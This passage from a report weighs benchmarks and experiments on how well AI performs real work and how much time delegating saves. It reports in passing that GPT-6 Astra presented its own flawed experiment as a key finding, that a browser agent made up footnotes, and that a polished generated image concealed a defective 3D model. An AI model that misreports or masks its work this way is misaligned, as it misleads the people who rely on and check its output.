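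Some of the rise came from giving the agents more time and better tools. The earliest agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Agents in the July round had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would. But Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4% after the testers had extended the time limit and installed more software. Most of the later increase therefore probably came from better models, though the second agent's criticism may also have helped.

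Brand and Burnham attribute the gap between the two tests partly to the greater length of the freelance projects and partly to AI's weakness with images, sound and video. The second explanation looks stronger, because within the index the models do no worse on projects that took the freelancer longer. GDPval mostly requires text and Office files, which the models produce directly, whereas making a 3D model or an animation requires operating specialised software and noticing when the result looks wrong.

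The same weakness makes AI a poor judge of such work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opens both versions and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The center tuned the judge until it matched human verdicts on older models, then tried it on two new ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people passed 6.3% and 8.3%, though it still ranked the models in roughly the right order. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D file.

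### Sufficient, average and superior answers

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tested AI on a far wider range of work, but in much smaller pieces. The team began with O*NET's task list and kept the tasks that, by GPT-4's estimate, AI would speed up by at least 10%. This condition is looser than the 50% used for exposure, and 62.6% of tasks met it. GPT-5 then turned each task into scenarios of about 150 words that contained all the information needed to answer. Each scenario had to call for a written result, so the AI only had to write something, even for a mechanic's task.

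Forty-one models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered work scenarios in up to 700 words. US workers with at least six months' experience in the relevant occupation judged the answers. Each judge first confirmed that the scenario was realistic, then rated five answers from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see them. The researchers did not tell the judges that AI had written the answers. They discarded and replaced about 43% of the responses they first collected from judges, for instance because a judge had failed attention checks or hardly varied the ratings. The final data included 60,845 ratings covering 6,648 tasks.

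A rating of 7 meant that the answer was usable without edits and just good enough, 8 that it matched an average worker's, and 9 that it was better. Across all models:

- 60% of answers were at least good enough
- 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's
- 27% were better than an average worker's

Quoting a single number from the study therefore means choosing a standard. The 49.7% figure is the closest equivalent to a GDPval score, but it is an average that includes old and small models people would not normally choose for the work today.

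The share of usable answers differs less between fields than one might expect. It ranges from 49.8% for legal tasks to 69% for installation, maintenance and repair, with computing and mathematical tasks at 55.6% and office and administrative support at 63.9%. The figure for installation, maintenance and repair covers only the written parts of the job, such as explaining a fault to a customer, and not the physical repairs.

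The study's data on models end in 2025, although workers kept rating answers until July 2026. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models of each period gave usable answers about 60% of the time in spring 2024 and just over 70% of the time in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend has held, the rate should now be a little under 80%. Mertens and colleagues project rates of 88% to 97% by 2030, depending on how long the task takes. They call this an upper bound because they doubt that the growth in computing power can continue. Later results from the Remote Labor Index show no sign of a slowdown so far.

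The larger doubt is about the scenarios, which gave the AI information that workers in most jobs have to find out for themselves, such as what the customer wants, which file is current and who has to approve the result. The researchers acknowledge that integrating such information can be difficult and costly in practice. A judge who reads an answer for a few minutes and never has to use it will also miss some errors that a colleague would discover a week later. The study measures how often AI writes something acceptable once a person has set up the task well, which is useful for deciding whether to delegate a task but is poor evidence for eliminating a job.

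### Whether longer tasks are harder for AI

The evaluation group METR popularized a different measure, the time horizon. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a person. METR estimates it mainly from software and research tasks with clear right answers. A model with a one-day horizon would succeed at about half the one-day tasks in any job only if longer tasks get harder in the same way across all jobs.

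Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to their own data:

Probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β log₁₀ T))

T is the time a person needs for the task, in minutes. α sets the overall level of success, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For usable answers, the estimates are 1.02 for α and −0.27 for β. These values give a 10-minute task a 68% chance of success, a 100-minute task 62%, and a 1,000-minute task 55%.

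When they fitted the curve to METR's data, they got a slope (β) of −1.08, much steeper than MIT's. If a model succeeds half the time on a task, making the task ten times as long lowers the success rate to 25% with METR's slope, but only to 43% with MIT's.

The slope affects how workers would experience progress. If it is steep, AI succeeds at nearly all short tasks and fails at nearly all tasks above a certain length, so each improvement quickly makes it able to do a new group of tasks. Mertens and colleagues call this a "crashing wave". They call the flat case a "rising tide", in which success rates rise a little each year on all tasks and people have advance warning.

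They also offer an explanation for the difference. Suppose a task contains a number of steps that all have to go right, and the number grows with the task's length as

N = N₀ × T^γ

The AI succeeds if it completes N such steps without a fatal mistake. How far it gets varies between attempts, with a spread of σ. Under suitable assumptions about that spread, this produces the curve above with β = −γ/σ. The slope is steep when γ is large, meaning that longer tasks contain many more steps that depend on each other. For example, a long program can fail because of one wrong line, while a long report may still be good enough with one weak paragraph.

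This explanation is plausible but untested. Another possibility is that the scenarios supply information a worker would have to gather. If a task takes a person 20 hours because they have to gather that information, the AI is doing a short task that is recorded as a long one. The researchers also found that leaving out METR's shortest tasks hardly changed its slope, and that the workers' estimates of task length would have to be off by a typical factor of more than five to hide a slope of −1.08.

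The Remote Labor Index gives the AI a client's actual brief instead of such a scenario, and the AI has to deliver the whole project. Success there doesn't fall with project length either, and if anything it rises slightly. Models fail at some tasks that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but finish some coding work in minutes that would take the person hours. Length was therefore a poor guide to success outside software in two very different tests. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) cites another reason for caution, which is that METR's horizons on tasks that require clicking around a screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures.

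Flat curves also make it hard to interpret time horizons, the task lengths that models can manage at a given success rate. In the MIT data, the best models of spring 2024 had a horizon of about an hour and a half at a 60% success rate. At an 80% success rate, the horizon never passed five minutes at any point up to late 2025. Horizons doubled every 2.7 months, but on a nearly flat curve even a small rise in the success rate lengthens the horizon greatly. Mertens and colleagues prefer to report the success rate, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

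### Why meeting 65% of the requirements is still a failure

Epoch AI has tried to measure more directly whether AI could replace workers, by giving it tasks that Epoch's own staff do. In February 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho picked three tasks from his job and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get AI to do it.

The first task was to rebuild an interactive web page for an economic model with more than 40 parameters. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, quickly made a page that worked, but many of its predictions were far from the real model's. For the second task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from survey data that Ho supplied. After two rounds of feedback and about 40 comments, Ho still thought it would be easier to rewrite the piece from scratch. The third and dullest task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes Ho about two hours.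 OpenAI's browser agent copied the main text to one site but made up the footnotes.

Ho gave AI an even chance of managing the web page by late 2027, the transfer by mid-2028 and the article by around the end of 2028. He didn't expect to lose his job at that point, because he would move on to work that AI still couldn't do.

In October, Epoch AI expanded this into a larger test, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. It gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of experiments. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. Each had one attempt per task and no help.

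In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), staff graded the models' results against a rubric listing the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye count that as failure because they would reject or send back every one of those results if it came from a colleague. By their standard, AI can take over a task when it meets every requirement.

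Strict grading reflects how people use finished work, since a report with sound data and a wrong conclusion misleads its readers however many other requirements it meets. The unmet requirements also tend to be the difficult ones. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it limited the length of other models' answers so severely that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Most of the experiment may have been fine, but an experienced researcher would have to find the error, understand it, repeat the runs and rewrite the conclusion.

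If a task has ten requirements and AI meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all ten in only 35% of attempts. At 65% per requirement, it meets all ten about once in 75 attempts. Real requirements aren't independent, so these figures are only a guide, but they show how a model can meet about two-thirds of the requirements and still complete almost no tasks. By the same arithmetic, the share of completed tasks can rise sharply once the rubric score is already high.

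Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step in their daily work.

Removing tasks that AI could already do was sensible, but a test built this way will always show AI failing. The finding that AI completed none of the tasks therefore applies to the work that Epoch AI's staff still do, rather than all the work they used to do.

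The next round had a similar result. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although they score about the same on Epoch AI's general capabilities index. Two Claude models reached the level of a hired contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and fail to identify the most important findings.

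OpenAI's figures on its own research work look more favourable. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate depends strongly on the type of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

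However, OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and presumably skip those they expect the models to fail. If they delegate harder tasks as the models improve, the success rate will understate the models' progress. Epoch AI's testers picked tasks that matter to their work and involve judgement, regardless of the models' chances of success. A success rate on delegated tasks is useful to the person delegating, but it doesn't measure the share of the whole job that AI could do.

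### Why the tests disagree

| Test | Work tested | What the AI receives | Standard | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Documents, spreadsheets and emails from 44 occupations | Instructions and the relevant files | At least as good as an expert's version | 74% of tasks (February 2026) |
| MIT study | Written answers for 6,648 O*NET tasks | A 150-word scenario with all the facts | Usable without edits | Just over 70% on 90-minute tasks (2025 models) |
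| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, many in design and media | The client's brief and files | At least as good as the freelancer's version | 15.8% of projects (July 2026) |
| Epoch AI | A few tasks from its own staff's work | About what a new employee would get | Every requirement for an employee's work | No task (November 2026) |

The models' age explains little of the difference in scores, since the older models scored highest. The studies' different standards for success explain more. Epoch AI's 82% would be the highest number in the table if it reported only the average share of requirements met. Mertens and colleagues' score would drop sharply if they counted only answers better than an average worker's.

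The tidiness of these tests probably matters most when judging whether AI could do a whole job. GDPval and the MIT study both give the AI exactly the information it needs. Brand and Burnham point out that in an office the same information is scattered across several applications, among unrelated files, and that people usually clarify the goal as they work. They discuss a third test, APEX-Agents, which deliberately includes many irrelevant documents in the AI's workspace. Its 480 tasks come from investment banking, consulting and corporate law and take about two hours each, much less than GDPval's. The top score in February 2026 was 30%, partly because the test's creators also revised the tasks to make them harder for AI.

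A model's score can depend heavily on which tasks a test includes. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a test of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, report scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Fable 5.2, and note that safety filters lowered both by blocking some of the work. They criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, since many ordinary tasks don't justify the price of the best models. That is a fair argument if the aim is to tell the best models apart. But a test built from ordinary occupations is more relevant to whether AI could replace bookkeepers, and a low score in chip design reveals almost nothing about bookkeeping work.

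Ho goes further and argues that GDPval failed as an early indicator of automation, because models matched the experts soon after its release while AI's effects on the economy remained muted. But those effects could be muted because firms are slow to adopt a tool that works, rather than because the test overstates AI's abilities. Ho's own three tasks, from the same month as the 74%, are better evidence because AI failed all of them over things that a self-contained test leaves out, such as unfamiliar websites and an editor's preferences.

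Epoch AI's method comes closest to testing whether AI could replace a worker. But it has covered only about a dozen tasks at one research organisation, and the graders know whose job is being tested. The Remote Labor Index is a better test for freelance illustrators or animators, because they work mostly from a client's brief.

### When delegating a task saves time

A success rate becomes useful once it is combined with the time it takes to check the work. Suppose a person needs H minutes to do a task. If they give it to AI, they spend R minutes on instructions and checking. They accept a share p of the results, and when they reject one, they do the task themselves. The expected time is

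R + (1 − p)H

Delegating saves time when this is less than H, which simplifies to

R / H < p

AI saves time only if its success rate exceeds the ratio of checking time to working time. For a two-hour task that takes 20 minutes to check, H is 120 and R is 20, so the success rate must exceed one in six, or about 17%. If p is 0.7, the expected time is 20 + 0.3 × 120 = 56 minutes, less than half the original two hours. If p is 0.15, it is 20 + 0.85 × 120 = 122 minutes, slightly longer than doing the task without AI.

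So the success rate at which AI becomes useful depends on how quickly someone can tell good work from bad. A person who knows both languages can judge a translated sentence in seconds, but checking a financial model may take nearly as long as building it. At OpenAI's 46% success rate, a researcher with a three-hour task saves time if writing instructions and checking the work take less than 83 minutes. At the 25% rate for code that serves models, the limit for a three-hour task would be 45 minutes.

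Fable 5 has a success rate of 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index. At that rate, letting it try an 11.5-hour project first saves time on average if instructions and checking take less than 109 minutes. On time alone, a freelancer who can spot a bad result within an hour would benefit from doing so.

Computing costs may affect whether AI could replace workers. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. If every attempt used the full amount, computing would cost about $950 per accepted project, compared with a median project price of $200 and an average of about $600. Most attempts stayed below the limit, so the actual cost is lower, but for a small project it could still exceed the value of the time saved.

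The formula treats a rejected result as worthless, which is often too pessimistic. If a rejected draft still saves a share s of the work, the expected time becomes

R + (1 − p)(1 − s)H

In the example with p at 0.15, a draft that saves 30% of the work cuts the expected time from 122 to 91 minutes. Most of the gain comes from augmentation, since a person still finishes 85% of the tasks. But the saving, s, can also be zero, as with Ho's article, or negative if a plausible draft misleads its reader.

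A separate success rate p for each kind of task is also more useful than an average. Someone whose work is half monitoring and half programming, with success rates like OpenAI's, would average 52%. If checking takes 40% as long as the work in both cases, a worker using the average would delegate everything, but would do better to delegate only the monitoring.

### The cost of errors that checking misses

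So far the formula assumes that every accepted result is good. Let q be the share of all results that someone accepts despite a serious error, and L the time it later takes to put such an error right. Then the expected time is

R + (1 − p)H + qL

An error rate that seems negligible in a test can determine whether delegating a task to AI makes sense. In the earlier example, a two-hour task had a 70% acceptance rate and an expected time of 56 minutes. If colleagues build on a result before anyone notices an error in it, the error might take 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes, to fix. If 2% of results contain such an error, the expected time rises to 104 minutes and most of the saving is gone. At 3%, it rises to 128 minutes, which is longer than the person would have taken without AI.

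People also make serious errors, and a fair comparison counts them. If a person working alone makes a mistake that takes 40 hours to fix in 1% of cases, the task takes an average of 144 minutes instead of 120. None of the four tests measures q, because their judges record which work they accept and nobody checks afterward for errors they missed.

Less checking lowers R but raises q, and quick checks often miss AI's errors. GPT-5.5's bathroom picture looked fine, and the problems showed only when someone opened the 3D file. GPT-6 Astra's write-up presented the failed runs in its experiment as a finding, so a reader would have had to look at the settings to see that they were a mistake.

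If an employer drops checking altogether, R falls to zero and every faulty result goes out. With f as the share of faulty results, the expected cost is fL, so automating the task saves time only if

f < H / L

If an email takes five minutes to write and a bad reply leads to an hour of apologies, leaving a model unchecked saves time only if no more than about 8% of its replies are bad. For the two-hour task where an error wastes 40 hours, the limit is 5%. The MIT study's best models failed to give a usable answer nearly 30% of the time on 90-minute tasks, so leaving them unchecked would save time only where a failure wastes less than about three and a half times as long as the work itself takes.

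Some errors do far more harm than the time lost repairing them. The Justified Posteriors notes on GDPval attribute 2.7% of the AI's losses to catastrophic errors, such as insulting a customer or advising someone to commit fraud or do something physically harmful. The notes presume that human experts make such errors much less often, but give no figure for them. Newer models may also make them less often. If the same share applied to a model that loses 26% of its comparisons, about one result in 140 would contain such an error, and an office that sent out 1,000 results a day unchecked would send about seven.

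## Experiments on workers who use AI

People are poor judges of whether AI saves them time, but researchers can measure its effect with a controlled experiment. They give people comparable tasks, randomly choose who may use AI, and compare the time taken, the quality of the work or the amount finished. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more motivated or better at their jobs than people who don't, and a simple comparison of the two groups would include that difference in the measured effect of AI.

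Experiments on workers who use AI don't test how well AI works alone. If people with AI write better reports, the improvement may come from the AI or from what people do with its drafts. To tell these apart, researchers also need to grade reports that the AI wrote by itself.

An experiment doesn't measure the effect of AI on jobs, because it ends before employers decide what to do with the time saved. Suppose AI cuts the time it takes to write a report by 40%, and an employee spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week on reports. That frees four hours, a tenth of the week, which the employer might use for more reports, for other work, or to manage with fewer people.

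The same effect can be reported as time saved or as a larger percentage gain in output per hour, and headlines tend to use the larger number. Someone who takes 40% less time gets 67% more done per hour, because 1 / 0.6 is about 1.67.

### Writing and consulting in 2023

For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals in early 2023, within three months of ChatGPT's release. The participants included marketers, grant writers, data analysts and managers. Each did two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. Each task took 20 to 30 minutes, and higher-quality work earned a bonus. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT and were allowed to use it on the second. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that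 both groups had the inconvenience of signing up for a tool. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the texts from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI.

The group that wasn't given access to ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average for the second task. The group with access took 11 minutes (40%) less, and its grades were 18% higher. Only 80% of the group with access used ChatGPT, and 10% to 20% of the other group used it too, so the effect of using it was probably larger than these differences.

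Most participants added little to what ChatGPT wrote. A third said they had submitted its first answer unedited. Those who edited were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in the text, and longer editing didn't raise their grades. Noy and Zhang also had the graders assess raw ChatGPT output, and the texts from people who used ChatGPT scored no higher. This suggests that ChatGPT would have done about as well on these tasks without human editing.

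But the tasks suited ChatGPT unusually well, because they came with complete instructions and required neither knowledge of a particular company nor precise facts. Noy and Zhang left out factual accuracy partly because checking it would have exceeded their budget for graders, and they expected smaller time savings in real jobs, where someone has to check the facts. When they surveyed the participants again two weeks later, about a third of those not using ChatGPT at work said it wasn't useful there, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products.

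After two months, 42% of the people given access to ChatGPT had used it at work in the previous week, compared with 27% of the others. The experiment assigned access at random, so at least part of the link between early experience and later use is causal. The survey by Bick and colleagues could not fully rule out that early users were simply keener on AI.

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and his co-authors tested AI on more demanding work with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They released their results in September 2023, and Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarises them. Some consultants worked without AI, some used GPT-4, and some used GPT-4 with a short introduction to writing prompts. On an assignment to develop a new product and bring it to market, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks and worked about 25% faster, and graders rated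 their work about 32% higher.

For another assignment, which had a right answer, the consultants had to advise on a brand strategy using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The notes contained subtle clues that changed the meaning of the figures. Of the consultants working without AI, 84.5% got the answer right, compared with 70.6% of those using GPT-4 and 60% of those who used GPT-4 and received the introduction to prompting. GPT-4 processed the numbers correctly but missed the clues in the interviews, and many consultants accepted its wrong conclusion.

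This experiment comes close to measuring the errors that people accept from AI, which tests of AI's finished work mostly miss. The share of wrong answers rose from 15.5% without AI to 29.4% with it, or to 40% among consultants who were also given an introduction to using it. A current model might well catch the clue that the AI missed. The researchers also built the case around that clue, so the result doesn't show how often AI misleads consultants in ordinary work. Their explanation of the errors probably still applies. Two tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of what AI can do, and a confident, well-written answer doesn't show which side a task is on. Dell'Acqua and his co-authors call this uneven boundary the "jagged technological frontier".

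### Law, customer service and office work

Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota has co-authored several experiments on legal work, covering successive generations of AI. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave law students realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. The students with GPT-4 were much faster, but their analysis was only slightly and inconsistently better.

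Newer tools also improved the quality of the work. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) compared students working without AI with others using either OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons through a problem before answering, or Vincent AI, which bases its answers on legal sources it looks up. The sample was 127 students (Michigan Law, 2025). The tools raised productivity by 50% to 130% on five of six tasks, with especially good results for persuasive letters and the analysis of complaints. Vincent AI did this without increasing the number of invented statements, a known danger in legal work. Both tools date from 2024, so these gains probably understate what current tools can do. However, the participants were students who didn't have to answer to clients or a court.

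AI alone can also outperform people who use AI. In *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, Choi and Schwarcz (2025) found that GPT-4 performed like a mediocre law student when given basic prompts. With the best prompts, it outperformed the average student, both with and without access to AI. They suggest that for some tasks it may become better to leave people out entirely. That follows for exam questions if someone has already found the best prompt, which takes human work, but it leaves open who would work out what a client's question is.

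Field experiments test AI on people's real work. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes one at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, which gave an AI assistant to randomly chosen customer service agents. Agents with the assistant identified customers' problems sooner, finished chats faster and received better ratings. However, customers contacted the company again just as often, so service did not improve on the study's objective measure of quality.

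National Law Review's *Cybernetic Teammate* (2025) summarises an experiment with 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Individuals with AI performed about as well as two-person teams without it. How much labour this saves depends on how much the second person was contributing. Two people rarely produce work twice as good as one person's, so the result doesn't show that AI replaced one of them.

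*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites a large field experiment on general office work in which AI saved people time without detectably changing the mix of tasks they did. An employer who wants staff to spend less time on email and more with clients may therefore have to reorganise the work as well as provide the software.

Productivity gains tend to shrink as the setting gets closer to ordinary work. In their review of research up to September 2025, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put typical gains at 20% to 60% in controlled experiments and 15% to 30% in field experiments. Gains were generally lower still in studies of firms that introduced AI without a researcher deciding who got it. One likely reason is that more than 70% of the experiments they reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks, while much professional work has unclear goals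 and depends on what colleagues are doing.

### Whether beginners or experts gain more

In most of the early experiments, the weaker workers gained more from AI. Among the Boston consultants, those in the bottom half on an initial test improved by 31% with AI, and those in the top half by 11%. The lowest-skilled law students gained most from GPT-4 in the first legal experiment, and less experienced staff gained most in the best-known study of customer support agents, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond.

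Noy and Zhang's data suggest a simple reason. Among people without ChatGPT, the grades for the two tasks had a correlation of 0.41, because good writers tended to do well both times. With ChatGPT, it fell to 0.14. If everyone hands in roughly the same AI text, everyone gets roughly the same grade, so

change in grade = AI's grade − the person's own grade

In the experiment, the good writers kept their grades and saved about ten minutes by using AI. Their grades would have fallen if they had matched the grade of a weaker AI text. For example, if the AI's text deserved a 5, someone who would have earned a 6 would lose one point by using it, while someone who would have earned a 3 would gain two.

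In a 2026 experiment at the University of Minnesota, about 100 law students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one group from the outset and the other only to edit the final version, according to Midwest Frontier AI. Early use tended to improve weak first drafts and worsen first-rate ones, according to TaxProf Blog, but it didn't harm the students' later understanding of the material.

When people paste in an AI's answer unchanged, the gain in their performance is a poor measure of how much they learned. The weaker writers in Noy and Zhang's experiment didn't necessarily become better writers, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues interpret such gains as a sign of automation. Noy and Zhang recruited experienced professionals, and the weaker writers were those who had scored low on the first task, so comparing them with the high scorers is different from comparing trainees with veterans.

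The evidence on complex tasks is mixed, and the delegation formula helps explain why. AI saves time if its success rate is higher than R / H, the ratio of checking time to working time. Suppose a newcomer needs three hours to fix a fault in a program and a veteran needs 40 minutes. If either would spend 25 minutes instructing the AI and checking its answer, the ratio is 14% for the newcomer and 63% for the veteran. Delegating to an AI that succeeds half the time would therefore save time on average for the newcomer but not for the veteran.

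But experience also makes checking faster. If the veteran can judge the answer in ten minutes and the newcomer needs two hours, checking takes 25% as long as doing the task for the veteran and 67% as long for the newcomer, so the veteran should now be the one to delegate. Experts therefore gain more than newcomers when experience speeds up checking more than it speeds up the work.

Experts can perform worse with AI for reasons unrelated to its answers. Alibaba's customer service agents handle several chats at once. When the top performers used the AI assistant, they stayed away from each chat for longer and replied more slowly while resolving the problem, and more of their customers got in touch again immediately afterward. They may have relied on the assistant to keep one conversation going while they handled others.

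### METR's first experiment with programmers

Early experiments with programmers found large productivity gains, but often on artificial tasks or with measures that AI can inflate. In one, programmers with AI took 56% less time to build a very basic web server, a standard exercise that probably appears often in AI models' training data. Others counted lines of code, which can increase just because AI writes longer programs.

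Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, set out to avoid both problems. They recruited 16 developers of large open-source programs and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their programs for five years on average, and the programs averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real work that needed doing, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each item would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that item.

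Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, AI couldn't make them look more productive by splitting the work into more pieces. Where they could use AI, they were free to choose any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The result is the percentage change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

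Becker and colleagues estimated that AI increased the time the developers took by 19%, across 246 tasks averaging two hours. The confidence interval, the range of values consistent with the data, ran from a 2% increase to a 39% increase.

The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts 38%. The developers forecast fairly accurately which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged the difference AI made, perhaps because nobody does the same task both with and without it.

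Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They also knew their programs so well that they could often make a change quickly themselves, which left little time for AI to save. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew better. But the review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reports that familiarity with a project increases the gain from AI, so the effect of familiarity may depend on the kind of program or tool. Becker and colleagues warn that their data are too thin to establish any single cause of the slowdown.

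Discussing the result in Fortune, the economist Anders Humlum said that experienced people whose methods already work well may be wrong to push AI into their main task. That was sensible advice in 2025, but it is much less safe now because AI agents can carry out long programming projects that the tools of early 2025 could not.

### The follow-up and the people who refused to work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of them from the first experiment. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026), METR estimated that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

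Both intervals include zero, so each result on its own is consistent with AI making no difference. METR also considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for pay. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they held back certain tasks because the coin flip might require them to work without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

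An experiment underestimates the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI saves 5% on six of them and 50% on the other four. AI would cut the total from 100 hours to 77, a saving of 23%. If the developer submits only the first six tasks, the researchers measure a saving of 5%. The estimate is also too low when the people who benefit most from AI refuse to take part. METR therefore thinks the true time saving was probably larger than its estimates.

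This argument assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI would speed up, and the first experiment gives some reason to doubt it. An outside reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, modestly supports the assumption. It found a time saving of 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a large difference, so the real difference may be smaller. A rough adjustment for the missing tasks and people raised the overall saving from 6% to 20%, but the higher figure is only illustrative because no calculation can recover tasks that nobody submitted.

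METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Agents also made time harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running and then didn't know how many hours to record for the original task. Some developers didn't finish tasks they had to do without AI. If those were the slow tasks, the average time without AI came out too low, which would again hide part of the time saved.

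The first experiment may have had a weaker form of the same bias, since developers who relied heavily on AI had less reason to join. Even so, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially. Developers have become so unwilling to work without AI that it probably no longer slows them down, but their reluctance is poor evidence of how much time it saves. Some participants in the first experiment found working with AI less tiring, which is a reason to keep using it even when it saves no time.

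### Faster work and more valuable work

People also start doing different work once they have AI. *Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) shows how much this can distort a measured gain. In one example, an engineer spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone reviews before accepting. Each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer produces four of each. Then AI halves the time a pull request takes. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

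There are at least three ways to state the gain:

- The old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%.
- The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%.
- The value of a day's work rises by something in between. If value is √(documents × pull requests), it goes from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 41%.

The gaps between the three gains widen as AI gets better. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the gains are 67%, 200% and 124%. The engineer could truthfully report working three times as fast while producing only 2.2 times the value. METR uses "Cadillac task" to mean low-value work that people do only because AI has made it quick.

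The gain on the old work is the most relevant figure for replacement. In the first version of the example, a firm that wants exactly what four engineers used to produce now needs three. A manager who relied on the 50% figure would expect to need only 2.7 and would end up short of staff. The ordering of the three figures assumes that people know where AI helps them and choose their work accordingly. Developers who overrate AI, as those in the first experiment did, may move towards work where it helps them little.

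### What self-reports can show

In *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics, doctoral students, founders and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The medians for three questions about the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. These questions included how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of the respondent without AI the team would have to hire.

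The gap between speed and value fits the example with the engineer, but the size of the reported gains is harder to believe. Working three times as fast means taking 67% less time, far more than the 18% reduction METR measured among its returning developers a few months earlier. Newer tools, the tasks missing from the experiment, and a shift towards work that suits AI could each explain part of the difference. Exaggeration could also explain some of it. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them, and it is confident that both overstated their gains.

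METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR suspects that they adjusted their estimates with its earlier experiment in mind, though they may have adjusted too much, or may do work that AI helps with less. The sample is also far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, many of the other respondents came from its staff's networks, and half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code.

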